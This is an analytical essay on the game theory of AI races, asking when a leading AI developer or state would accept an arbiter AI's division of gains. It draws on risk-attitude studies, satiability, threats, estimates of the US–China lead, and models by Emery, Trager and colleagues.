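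It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly in only 22 per cent of tests and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17 per cent. They did not run this full test on the seven models in the main comparison, so the differences between those models may reflect response habits more than strategy.

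When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points among the models they tested this way. If AI advice works similarly, an AI adviser could recommend that a leader race or consent largely because of how somebody had described the leader's attitude to risk.

### Who reaches the top

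The experiments with politicians involved legislators and local officeholders, so evidence on heads of government comes mostly from their biographies and conduct in office. Horowitz and Stam, in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, compiled the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. The leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars had served in the armed forces without seeing combat, or had once been rebels. Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force*, combined leaders' experiences, politics and psychological traits into a measure of hawkishness for the same period. A cautious leader may attack out of fear, so willingness to use force does not necessarily reflect a taste for gambling. Still, these studies suggest that a state's response to a rival's proposal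 for an arbiter AI could depend on who holds office at the time.

Studies conflict on whether company founders tolerate more risk than other people. *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members* (2019) surveyed people at four sites of an innovation and coworking centre and found that founders were the most tolerant of risk, even in small gambles. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, an experiment with 2,288 entrepreneurs, managers and employees, found that entrepreneurs considered themselves less risk-averse than the others. When choices carried real rewards, however, entrepreneurs differed only in being less averse to losses. Xu and Ruef, in *The myth of the risk-tolerant entrepreneur*, found that Americans in the early stages of starting a business were more risk-averse than other people.

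Even if founders on average are cautious, the most successful ones may not be. If 50 cautious companies all grow steadily, while 45 of 50 bold ones collapse and the other five grow enormously, the five largest companies at the end will all be bold. The race game has the same bias, because Unsafe choices move a company further. Pham and colleagues calculate that the human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than the losers. Former rebels who became heads of state had also survived a contest in which they could have lost everything.

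This argument is especially strong for an AI leader, because the leader is the side that has done best so far. But a founder who once staked a small company had much less to lose than the head of a dominant one, and gambling with a career is different from gambling with a country. Selection for past risk-taking makes the square-root curve a less safe assumption, but it doesn't show that leaders have the opposite curve.

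### A leader that wants total victory

Some leaders may value the whole prize more than twice as much as half of it. A ruler who wants to remake the world according to an ideology, or to be remembered as the one who won, may see little worth in a half share. Suppose the leader values a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole. Racing is still worth 0.64. The leader will accept the arbiter in return for a share s only if 0.9 × s² is at least 0.64, so s must be at least 0.84. A follower that values shares in proportion needs 0.18. The two add up to 1.02, slightly more than the whole prize, so no deal is possible.

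A deal would be possible again if the arbiter's chance of failure fell from 10 per cent to 6.7 per cent or less. It would also be possible if the follower had the square-root curve. The leader would then get between 84 and 97 per cent of the future, and the follower would accept because it feared being left with nothing. If both sides valued shares at their squares, the follower would need 42 per cent, and the two sides' demands would be much too far apart for a slightly safer arbiter to make a deal possible.

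An arbiter that awarded the whole prize by lottery would avoid this problem. Each side would end up with everything or nothing, as in a race, so the shape of the value curve would not matter, and both sides would still do better with a lottery at 80–20 odds than by racing. A leader that refused every division might still accept a lottery, but it would have to build and arm an arbiter with a one-in-five chance of handing everything to its rival.

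## Would part of the gains satisfy a leader?

A leader that wants total victory is hard to satisfy with part of the gains, because anything less than victory is worth little to it. Other leaders may mainly want things that cost little compared with the wealth advanced AI could create, such as long and comfortable lives for their people. Such leaders would be resource-satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources could almost fully meet their wants. Similarly, a thirsty person would pay a lot for the first litre of water and nothing for the thousandth.

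### When 1 per cent is enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to collaboration between rival AI projects. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's notes on that discussion, he thought rivals might find it easier than expected to compromise on an equitable outcome, because people have diminishing returns to resources. In another passage, which Haggstrom (2014) quotes on his blog, Bostrom considers converting the universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. That would probably kill everyone. But if people kept only the Milky Way, their civilisations could last there for billions of years, and a hundred billion galaxies would still go to producing pleasure.

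*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers a similar bargain between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being than people do from each unit of resources. It suggests giving the digital minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. To someone who wants the greatest total well-being, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. To an ordinary human, it may be over 90 per cent as good as humans having everything, because 0.01 per cent of such a future would still be enormous wealth. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder task would be keeping the arrangement stable, so that neither side later tramples the other, which is the problem an arbiter AI is meant to solve.

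Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a very rich world should set aside a small fraction of its resources for every "resource-satiable" value that has a little support and no direct opposition. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity".

If 1 per cent of the prize would meet all of a leader's wants, any share of 1 per cent or more is as good to it as total victory. In the running example, with an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, racing is worth 0.64 to the leader. Consenting is worth 1−f, where f is the arbiter AI's chance of failing. The leader therefore accepts an arbiter with up to a 36 per cent chance of failing, compared with 20 per cent when both sides valued shares in proportion to their size. At a 36 per cent failure rate, a follower that still values shares in proportion would need a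 quarter of the prize, which leaves the leader far more than it wants.

The highest failure rate a satiable leader will accept is 1 − p(1−d), where p is its chance of winning. If d is 20 per cent, the limit is 60 per cent for a leader with an even chance of winning, 24 per cent for one with a 95 per cent chance and 20 per cent for one that is certain to win.

These figures assume that the loser of a race gets nothing. If the follower would leave the leader 1 per cent after winning, the leader's wants would be met whoever won. Racing would be worth 0.8 to it, and it would refuse any arbiter with more than a 20 per cent chance of failing. A satiable leader therefore has most reason to consent when it expects its rival to leave it nothing. If each side trusted the other to share the gains after winning, which nobody could enforce, they would need an arbiter only to avoid the dangers of the race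 itself.

### How rich would a small share be?

The share that would satisfy a leader depends on how much wealth AI creates. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5 per cent of output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. They calculate that this would require the world economy to grow 50- to 75-fold, to about $6 quadrillion. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace the roughly six doublings needed would take about two centuries. But Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence.

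The United States now produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. If world output doubled six times, 1 per cent of it would be more than two and a half times what the United States produces today. With the arbiter from the running example and a 75–25 split, a leader that now produces a quarter of the world's output would have a 90 per cent chance of becoming 192 times as rich as it is now. Racing would give it a 64 per cent chance of becoming 256 times as rich. If the leader wants the things people now buy with money, it's hard to see how the extra wealth could justify the extra risk.

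Many people may also want only limited power. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of no power. People who seek high office are probably less likely to share this preference.

The argument from abundance is weaker if new technology creates new wants. According to the reading group's notes on *Superintelligence*, returns may diminish less in future if resources can buy more time to live, instead of entertainments that nobody has time for. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill give other examples in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want many blissful copies of themselves, collect galaxies, or keep building shrines to their own image.

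Forethought also estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6 per cent of the $800 billion a year their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. The essay uses these figures to question whether greater wealth will make people much more altruistic. They are also weak evidence against satiability, since people who had all they wanted for themselves might give away more. However, much billionaire wealth is shares in companies that the owners want to control, so the figures may reflect a desire for power more than for consumption.

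### Trading different wants

Even if both sides would always want more, both may gain from a deal because they want different things. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

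The ecologists care more about the diversity of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore offer to remove 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists value least. They would also offer to keep some of every species and to add lifelike robots and simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that this deal would guarantee each side a value of about 60. The movements gain even though the race in his example carries no danger of disaster.

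Tomasik weights each side's share by its chance of winning if the two kept fighting. That chance depends roughly on its money, political support and technology, and on how much these could grow. He thinks a small movement that is likely to grow shouldn't settle early, much as founders may refuse to sell a growing company. He notes that refusing can be a mistake, as when Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. He acknowledges that weighting shares this way means "might makes right", but sees no way around it. The weighting makes a compromise easier for a leader to accept, because the leader doesn't have to settle for an equal share.

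He also works through a case where the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, the same as the leader in the running example. He assumes that the welfarists' early gains take little from the ecologists and later ones take more. Giving the welfarists their first 20 points, for example, takes only 4 from the ecologists. He then finds the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The ecologists get about 88 points instead of 80, and the welfarists about 34 instead of 20.

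On the same curve, I calculate that some division would suit both sides even if the race were perfectly safe and the arbiter had up to a 15 per cent chance of failing. If the race carries the running example's 20 per cent chance of disaster, that limit rises to 32 per cent. The more the two sides want different things, the more risk they can accept in an arbiter.

The gain disappears if the parties want to use exactly the same resources in incompatible ways. In Tomasik's example, one party wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. If the first is twice as likely to win a conflict, it has no preference between a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources and a two-thirds chance of all of them, so only danger from the race could give it a reason to make a deal.

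Nobody has measured how much an AI leader and its rival want the same things. In the treaty in *AI 2027*, the two AIs reach a deal partly because one has little interest in Earth. Governments' goals are harder to separate, but one government might care most about its allies and its technology companies, and another about its borders and its own survival in office. The more such differences the negotiators find, the less they have to argue over a single percentage split of the gains.

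Such deals are rarer than this reasoning suggests they should be. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2008 that charities for and against gun control cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause both support. Neither side would lose ground to the other. Tomasik knows of no organisation that does this with opposed donations. He suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or may not want to admit weakness by accepting a rate other than one to one. Donors may also give partly to show which side they are on. An arbiter AI's terms would also raise the difficulty of admitting weakness, because they would show publicly which side was weaker.

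### Threats

Advanced AI could remove several obstacles to such trades. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts ironclad, and that AI delegates could spend plenty of time looking for deals that benefit both sides. In one of the essay's examples, a majority with common-sense values turns the Milky Way into its utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, settles all the other galaxies. Each group gets nearly everything it wants.

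But ironclad commitments can also support threats. If Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed. Forethought warns that even a small amount of resources used to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Many moral views count bad things more heavily than good ones, and some harms may take fewer resources to produce than any good that would compensate for them.

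Suppose a leader thinks that resources spent on harm do ten times as much damage as the same resources could do good. If 5 per cent of all resources go to carrying out threats, the damage cancels more than half of the good done by the other 95 per cent. At 10 per cent, the damage outweighs the good. Forethought adds that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

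Threats are a serious problem for a leader that a small share would satisfy. If it accepted 1 per cent of the gains because it needed no more, whoever held the other 99 per cent would have the resources to threaten everything it cared about. It would need either a much larger share than its wants require or an arbiter that stopped threats.

An arbiter AI could forbid extortion, meaning any act intended to make another party worse off unless it pays. It would have to distinguish extortion from hard bargaining, such as refusing to sell something. Forethought doubts whether a legal system that reliably prevented extortion would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. A party that expected to profit from threats would have reason to oppose the rule, or to demand payment for accepting it. In the model, f should include the chance that the arbiter permits extortion, breaks down or turns against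 the parties.

### Wants that a share cannot meet

Security is the clearest example of something a leader wants that resources alone can't provide. A state with three-quarters of the world's wealth could still be destroyed by a rival with the remaining quarter if that rival had the right weapons. An arbiter AI could provide security directly by stopping either party from attacking the other. Unlike territory, security would not have to be divided between them, because protecting the leader would not expose the follower to attack.

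If a leader wants only security, the calculation is the same as for a satiable leader. Racing gives it a 64 per cent chance of being safe, so it should accept any arbiter with less than a 36 per cent chance of failing. But it must trust the arbiter to protect it better than its own forces would. A leader that feared its rival might secretly control the arbiter could put the chance of failure at 40 per cent and refuse. An arbiter with authority over two countries would also not protect them from a third, unless the agreement gave it the power to deal with attacks from outside.

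Rank is harder to share because only one party can be first. Shulman and Bostrom call the pleasure people take in relative status or power over others "structurally scarce", and growth cannot change that. Still, a leader that only wants to finish ahead would be satisfied with 51 per cent. If the follower cares about wealth rather than rank, both can accept any leader's share between just over half and 82 per cent in the running example. The arbiter could guarantee that the leader stayed ahead, although a rising power might refuse to accept second place permanently.

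If both sides care only about being first, no division of resources gives both what they want. An arbiter could draw lots for first place. The parties could also agree to lead in different fields, such as space and medicine, but this works only if they care about different rankings. A leader that wants its lead to keep growing would be harder to satisfy, because the arbiter could ensure that only by holding the follower back.

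Some leaders want everyone to live under their own system, whether that is liberal democracy, one-party rule or a religion. They see each person living under another system as a loss, however rich they themselves become. A follower government that only wants to go on ruling its own people needs almost no resources to do so. But a leader with a universal ideology directly opposes that want, so it doesn't meet Bostrom and colleagues' condition of no direct opposition, and abundance can't settle the dispute.

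Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists also have aims for the whole world, and they can bargain because each cares more about some of its aims than others. A leader might care more about stopping torture and letting people emigrate than about which party governs. The leader and follower could then agree that an arbiter AI will enforce those rights everywhere and leave the follower's government in power. The leader would be unwise to offer money instead. Tomasik reports that people tend to become less willing to compromise when offered money to give up a sacred value, though they are more willing to trade one sacred value for another.

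The arbiter could also protect the right to persuade. Tomasik points out that many people welcome persuasion by evidence and argument but resent deceptive images or smear tactics. A leader convinced that its system is better might accept a deal that let it make its case in the follower's country, expecting to win people over in time. The follower's government might refuse because it feared that outcome, and the two would probably disagree about where argument ends and manipulation begins.

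Two parties with universal ideologies may have less to trade than their similarity suggests. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters but worship different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie could gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship can honour both gods. A leader and a follower face the same problem as Annie and Bob if each wants to convert the world to its own system.

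On some moral views, value grows in proportion to resources. A total utilitarian, for example, values a second galaxy of happy lives as much as the first. Abundance therefore gives a leader who holds such a view no extra reason to settle, and the basic model's break-even share of 71 per cent still applies.

Forethought thinks trade is especially unlikely to help when both parties hold views of this kind and don't discount the future. If one party valued bliss and the other wisdom, they could still gain from a "hybrid good", such as minds that are both very blissful and very wise. But if each wants a very particular use of every galaxy, they can probably do little better than divide the galaxies.

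A deal is much easier to reach if the follower is satiable. Suppose the leader values resources in proportion to their amount and the follower needs only 1 per cent of the prize. With the running example's arbiter, the follower would accept as little as 0.2 per cent, leaving the leader up to 99.8 per cent. Some division would be acceptable to both even if the arbiter had an almost 36 per cent chance of failing. Satiability in either party widens the range of acceptable divisions, so a leader who always wants more might do best to look for a rival who is easily satisfied. The follower would still try to bargain for much more than its minimum, since the leader would accept as little as 71 per cent.

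The leader's wants may also change as it grows richer, because once it has met the wants that are quickly satisfied, it spends its remaining money on those that are satisfied slowly or never. Forethought points out that the same bargaining procedure could therefore give very different results at different times. A leader that was satiable before an AI boom might accept less than 1 per cent then but insist on 71 per cent afterwards, unless it had foreseen how its wants would change and demanded the larger share from the start. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that agreements to share power after the arrival of artificial general intelligence are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply.

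## Can a leader know that it is ahead, and when is it most willing to sign?

A leader has a reason to settle its share early if its wants may grow with its wealth, or if its lead may be smaller than it thinks. The break-even share depends on p, the leader's chance of winning a race, which the leader has to infer from test scores, knowledge of its own unreleased systems and guesses about its rivals' systems.

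### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken first place. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for as long as 100 days.

Some of these changes meant little. In one, OpenAI's o1 took first place from o1-mini, another OpenAI model. Epoch also counts any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and it re-estimates old scores as new tests come in. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro on the index by 161 points to 160. In another edition of Epoch's scores, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch calculates that the top score has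 risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 0.3 points is about a week of progress. The margin of error around each score is about 11 points wide, or more than nine months of progress, though some of that error probably affects both models alike.

The lead has changed hands far less often between countries than between companies. Epoch AI found that every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four months to 14. The leading American company competes with other American companies as well as Chinese ones, so its chance of winning should be well below its government's. In the running example, racing has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster and the arbiter AI has a 10 per cent chance of failing. At those risks, a company with a 40 per cent chance of winning would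 accept a share as low as 0.36, while a government with an 80 per cent chance would want at least 0.71.

### Why the lead is hard to measure

Most recent estimates put the United States about half a year ahead of China. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an essay from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the gap at about six and a half months and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who put it at "six to nine months". Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and are often Chinese. The article suggests that the gap could now grow to nine months because the United States has tightened chip controls and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

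Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the lag. Companies release models at intervals, so a follower's model seldom scores exactly the same as an earlier model from the leader. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that an analyst can compare the follower with the leading model that scored just above it, the one that scored just below it, or a smooth trend line. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, came out in May 2026 and scores 153.2 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score six months earlier, and the leading model before it, GPT-5 Pro, had fallen short of it seven and a half months earlier. A trend line of 14 points a year puts Qwen3.7-Max about seven months behind the American leader of the time.

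Estimates of the gap as a percentage vary much more. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Tom's Hardware cites another index, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the best Chinese model has 47 points to the American leader's 65, or 28 per cent less. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which pushed the Chinese models slightly further behind. A percentage gap also has no fixed meaning, because adding 100 points to every score would shrink it without changing the models.

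Some tests can't distinguish between the strongest models. For El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, reporters and a testing company asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the main difference was cost, which ranged from about $4 to $49.

The software around a model could also distort a comparison. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on a test when the testers run every company's model with the same standard software, and 95 per cent with software its developer built for it. A rival that knew only the 60 per cent score would badly underestimate what the developer could do with the model, while one that knew only the 95 per cent score might overestimate the developer's lead over companies whose models ran on the standard software.

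Leaders also hide some of their capabilities. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Epoch dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. The article's guess is that this adds about two months to the American lead. If a Chinese company kept a strong model secret, Americans would overestimate their lead.

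Copying makes the lead even harder to predict. ChinaTalk relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, closes about half of that gap. Chinese companies can also buy older training data cheaply, pick up research ideas from blog posts, or steal a model's weights. A successful theft could erase a lead overnight, and the leader might not notice.

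The defences are improving, by the companies' own figures. Anthropic estimates that its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI reports that its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning in under 1 per cent of attempts, down from 54 per cent. But ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude, Anthropic's model. It also points out that a model's coding steps stay visible to the customer, who can run tests to check whether the code works. An American leader can't tell from today's seven-month lead whether next year's will be 13 months or three.

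### How doubt changes the terms

Suppose a leader would have a 95 per cent chance of winning if its lead is as large as it looks, but a 35 per cent chance if its rival has a strong unreleased model or has stolen the leader's own. If the leader thinks there is a one in four chance of the second case, its overall chance of winning is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35, or 0.8. This doubt lowers its break-even share from 0.84 to 0.71.

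A leader may also doubt whether a measured lead would decide the race. In the working paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) represent this with a number m, which they call decisiveness. A side's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−mΔ)), where Δ is its lead in performance. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's chance is 60 per cent if m is 2, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. The leader's break-even share is therefore 0.53, 0.68 or 0.87 respectively. Decisiveness is likely to be high if progress comes mainly from more computing power, and low if it depends on an idea that any side might find first.

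But doubt that lowers the leader's estimate of its own chance should also raise the follower's estimate of the follower's chance. If the two sides agree that the leader's chance has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, the bargaining range shifts from 0.71–0.82 to 0.53–0.64 but gets no wider, so a deal is no easier to find.

A deal becomes harder to reach if each side resolves its doubts in its own favour. Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while the follower puts its own chance at 0.4 instead of 0.2. The follower now wants 0.4 × 0.8/0.9, or 0.36, and the leader still wants 0.71. Together they want 1.07, more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both, although both would gain from a deal if they agreed on the odds.

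A deal is still possible if the two sides are slightly overconfident. Their estimates of their own chances can add up to as much as (1−f)/(1−d), where f is the arbiter's chance of failure and d is the chance that racing ends in disaster. In the example this limit is 1.125, so a leader at 0.8 can reach a deal with a follower that puts its own chance at up to 0.325. If the follower puts its chance at 0.4, a deal would require either an arbiter with at most a 4 per cent chance of failure or a race with at least a 25 per cent chance of disaster. Risk aversion would also help. If both sides valued shares at their square roots, the leader would accept as little as 0.51 of the prize and the follower at 0.4 as little as 0.13, leaving more than a third to bargain over.

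Emery and colleagues summarise a similar explanation from research on war, that conflict arises because each side tends to be too optimistic about its own chances. They also cite a result by Fey and Ramsay that peace is certain only if the joint cost of war is large enough. The evidence in the AI race makes this kind of optimism easy, since without inventing anything a Chinese official can cite China Daily's 3 per cent and an American official can cite the 18 points on Artificial Analysis's index.

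In principle, each side could use the other's estimate to correct its own. A leader that learned that its rival saw a 0.4 chance of winning should wonder what the rival knew, and lower its estimate of its own chance. But the rival would gain a larger share by claiming 0.4 even if it didn't believe it, as in Fearon's account of bluffing. The leader therefore needs evidence, which means seeing the rival's systems.

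### When does showing capabilities make a race safer?

Emery and colleagues model what happens when rivals can see each other's capabilities. Chance assigns a capability to each of two companies or states, and each chooses how much to spend on safety. Each unit of safety spending lowers a side's performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys its AI, and the less it has spent on safety, the more likely a disaster is. Each side's enmity measures how much it minds losing to the other.

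"Racing to the Precipice" compares three situations. In the first, nobody knows any side's capability, even their own. In the second, each side knows only its own, which resembles the present race. In the third, both capabilities are public. The first is at least as safe as the others, because a side that can't tell whether its effort will succeed has little reason to neglect safety. It is also the least realistic, since AI companies know a good deal about their own systems.

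Whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge depends on decisiveness (m), the degree to which small leads rather than luck decide the race. When capabilities are public, both sides spend more on safety if they see that they are far apart, and both cut corners to win if they see that they are close. When small leads decide the race, the corner-cutting outweighs the added safety and public knowledge is more dangerous, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found earlier. When luck matters more, public knowledge is safer. In the case that Emery and colleagues plot, with strong enmity, the switch comes at an m of about 6.

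The danger of a close race is clearest when the better performer always wins. The leader's safety level is then its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A leader that is only 0.09 ahead has a 90 per cent chance. In each case the leader cuts safety just far enough to keep a reckless follower from passing it.

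The model doesn't let the two sides sign an agreement, and the option of signing one changes how useful disclosure is. Suppose disclosure shows that the sides are level, and the danger of racing therefore rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Each side's break-even share is then 0.5 × 0.6/0.9, or 0.33, so any share for the leader between 0.33 and 0.67 would suit both. Disclosure in this case makes a deal easier to reach because it makes the race more dangerous. If the talks then failed, both sides would be in a worse race than before, so a cautious leader might want a draft agreement ready before either side opens its laboratories to inspection.

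### A gap neither too large nor too small

When there is an arbiter and the parties agree on the odds, the size of the lead affects who gets what but not whether a deal is possible. Without an arbiter, the size of the lead can also determine whether a deal is possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another working paper, models two states that build up AI knowledge through research. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and may turn out to be transformative AI, which gives the state that finds it first a lasting advantage. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states.

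The two states can make a bargain without an enforcer. The follower stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing permanently. Under the bargain, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gives up its chance of being first but gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

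When everyday AI advances are moderately valuable and the stakes of transformative AI are high, this bargain works only when the gap between leader and follower is medium-sized. If the gap is too small, the follower has a good chance of overtaking and prefers to race, and if it is too large, the leader has little to fear from a race and stops sharing. In one worked example, the bargain holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead, but the follower would break it at one and the leader would break it at three or more. Stafford and Trager see a similar pattern in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the nuclear powers offered civilian technology when several other states were close to building a bomb.

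The result depends on the value of everyday advances and on the stakes of the race. If everyday advances are worth little, a large gap is enough to prevent a race because a distant follower gives up, but if they are worth a great deal, no gap prevents one. Surprisingly, high stakes can make the leader more willing to share. In the worked case, the loss from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. When Stafford and Trager reduce that loss to equal the gain, the leader refuses to share whatever the gap, because it no longer fears a race enough.

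Paying the follower instead of sharing technology often fails. The leader keeps its knowledge to itself, so the gap widens until the leader could stop paying without fear of a race. The follower foresees this and plans to start racing again before it falls that far behind. The leader expects that and plans to stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats until neither side would keep the bargain even at the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the follower keeps its ability to race.

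The bargain can survive imperfect knowledge. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret and hold back what it finds. The bargain can still hold if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are so likely and harmful that secret research isn't worth the risk. In another version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to hand over something on a fixed schedule. That can also work, but the follower can't tell a leader that has been unlucky and has nothing left to hand over from one that is cheating, so the race then restarts by mistake.

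Copying already gives followers some of what this bargain would, without requiring any restraint in return. If the estimates relayed by ChinaTalk are right, copying keeps the American lead at about seven months instead of 13. Better defences against copying would lengthen that lead and give the American side less reason to bargain. Nobody knows whether 13 months would be too large a gap in Stafford and Trager's sense, because their model measures gaps in discoveries rather than months.

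### Signing early, handing over late

A leader gives up least by signing while the outcome is still open. Its break-even share is 0.44 at even odds and 0.84 when it has a 95 per cent chance of winning. A risk-averse leader also gains by signing early. Suppose two developers are level today, but in two years one of them will have a 95 per cent chance of winning, and nobody knows which. If they wait and then divide the prize by their chances, each gets either 95 per cent or 5 per cent. For a developer that values shares at their square roots, waiting is worth 0.54 on average and an equal split now is worth 0.64, counting the arbiter's 10 per cent chance of failure in both cases.

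A leader that expects its lead to grow may still want to wait, although waiting doesn't improve its true position. If it is sure that its chance will be 95 per cent next year, its chance is already 95 per cent today, and it should ask for 0.84 now. But it lacks evidence that would convince the follower. Leaders with the most private confidence are therefore the most likely to delay, whether or not they are right.

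The arbiter AI, however, may arrive only when the outcome is nearly settled. To enforce an agreement against a party that uses advanced AI to break it, the arbiter has to be about as capable as any AI that party could use. The leader would probably have an AI that capable first. If the present gap held, it would have one about seven months before China did. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, the American system speeds up research 200-fold, so seven months would bring more than a century of progress at the old pace. That figure may be far too high, but even a tenfold speed-up would give the leader almost six years of progress in that time.

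One answer is to promise early and hand over power in stages. The parties would fix their shares while the outcome is uncertain, start with inspections and shared technology, and transfer enforcement to the arbiter as it becomes capable of enforcing the deal. Plan A follows this order, with people enforcing its deal until 2040. In *AI 2027*, the two countries replace their chips at the same pace.

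Until the arbiter is running, though, each side keeps the promise only while it prefers its promised share to racing, which depends on how the gap between them changes. The table shows how far the leader's chance of winning can drift before one side wants to leave. It assumes the same dangers as in the running example and that both sides agree on the odds.

| Leader's promised share | Follower wants to leave if the leader's chance falls below | Leader wants to leave if its chance rises above |
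|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

An equal split that two level rivals sign today would therefore break down if one of them reached a 60 per cent chance of winning. If its chance reached 95 per cent, racing would be worth 0.76 to it and the promised half 0.45. The range of chances within which both parties would keep to an agreement is always 12.5 percentage points wide, and it would be narrower if a party could gain a head start by leaving in secret.

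The parties could let each side's share change with the gap between them. Neither would have a reason to leave, but both would have a reason to keep racing for a larger share, and neither would be insured against falling behind. They could instead hold the gap steady, as Stafford and Trager's bargain does. The leader would pass on technology at the pace of its own discoveries, and inspectors would check that neither side was pulling away. A leader that signed on these terms would stop extending its lead from the first day, but would not give up its power to enforce its own will until the end.

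A leader may fear that the early stages of a deal would let the follower catch up. A ChinaTalk article argues that they would shrink the lead less than people expect. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. The United States would lose part of its lead under limits on computing power, but probably not all of it. This would make a staged deal that began with delays or limits easier to accept. But the article concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement, which weakens the case for signing one.

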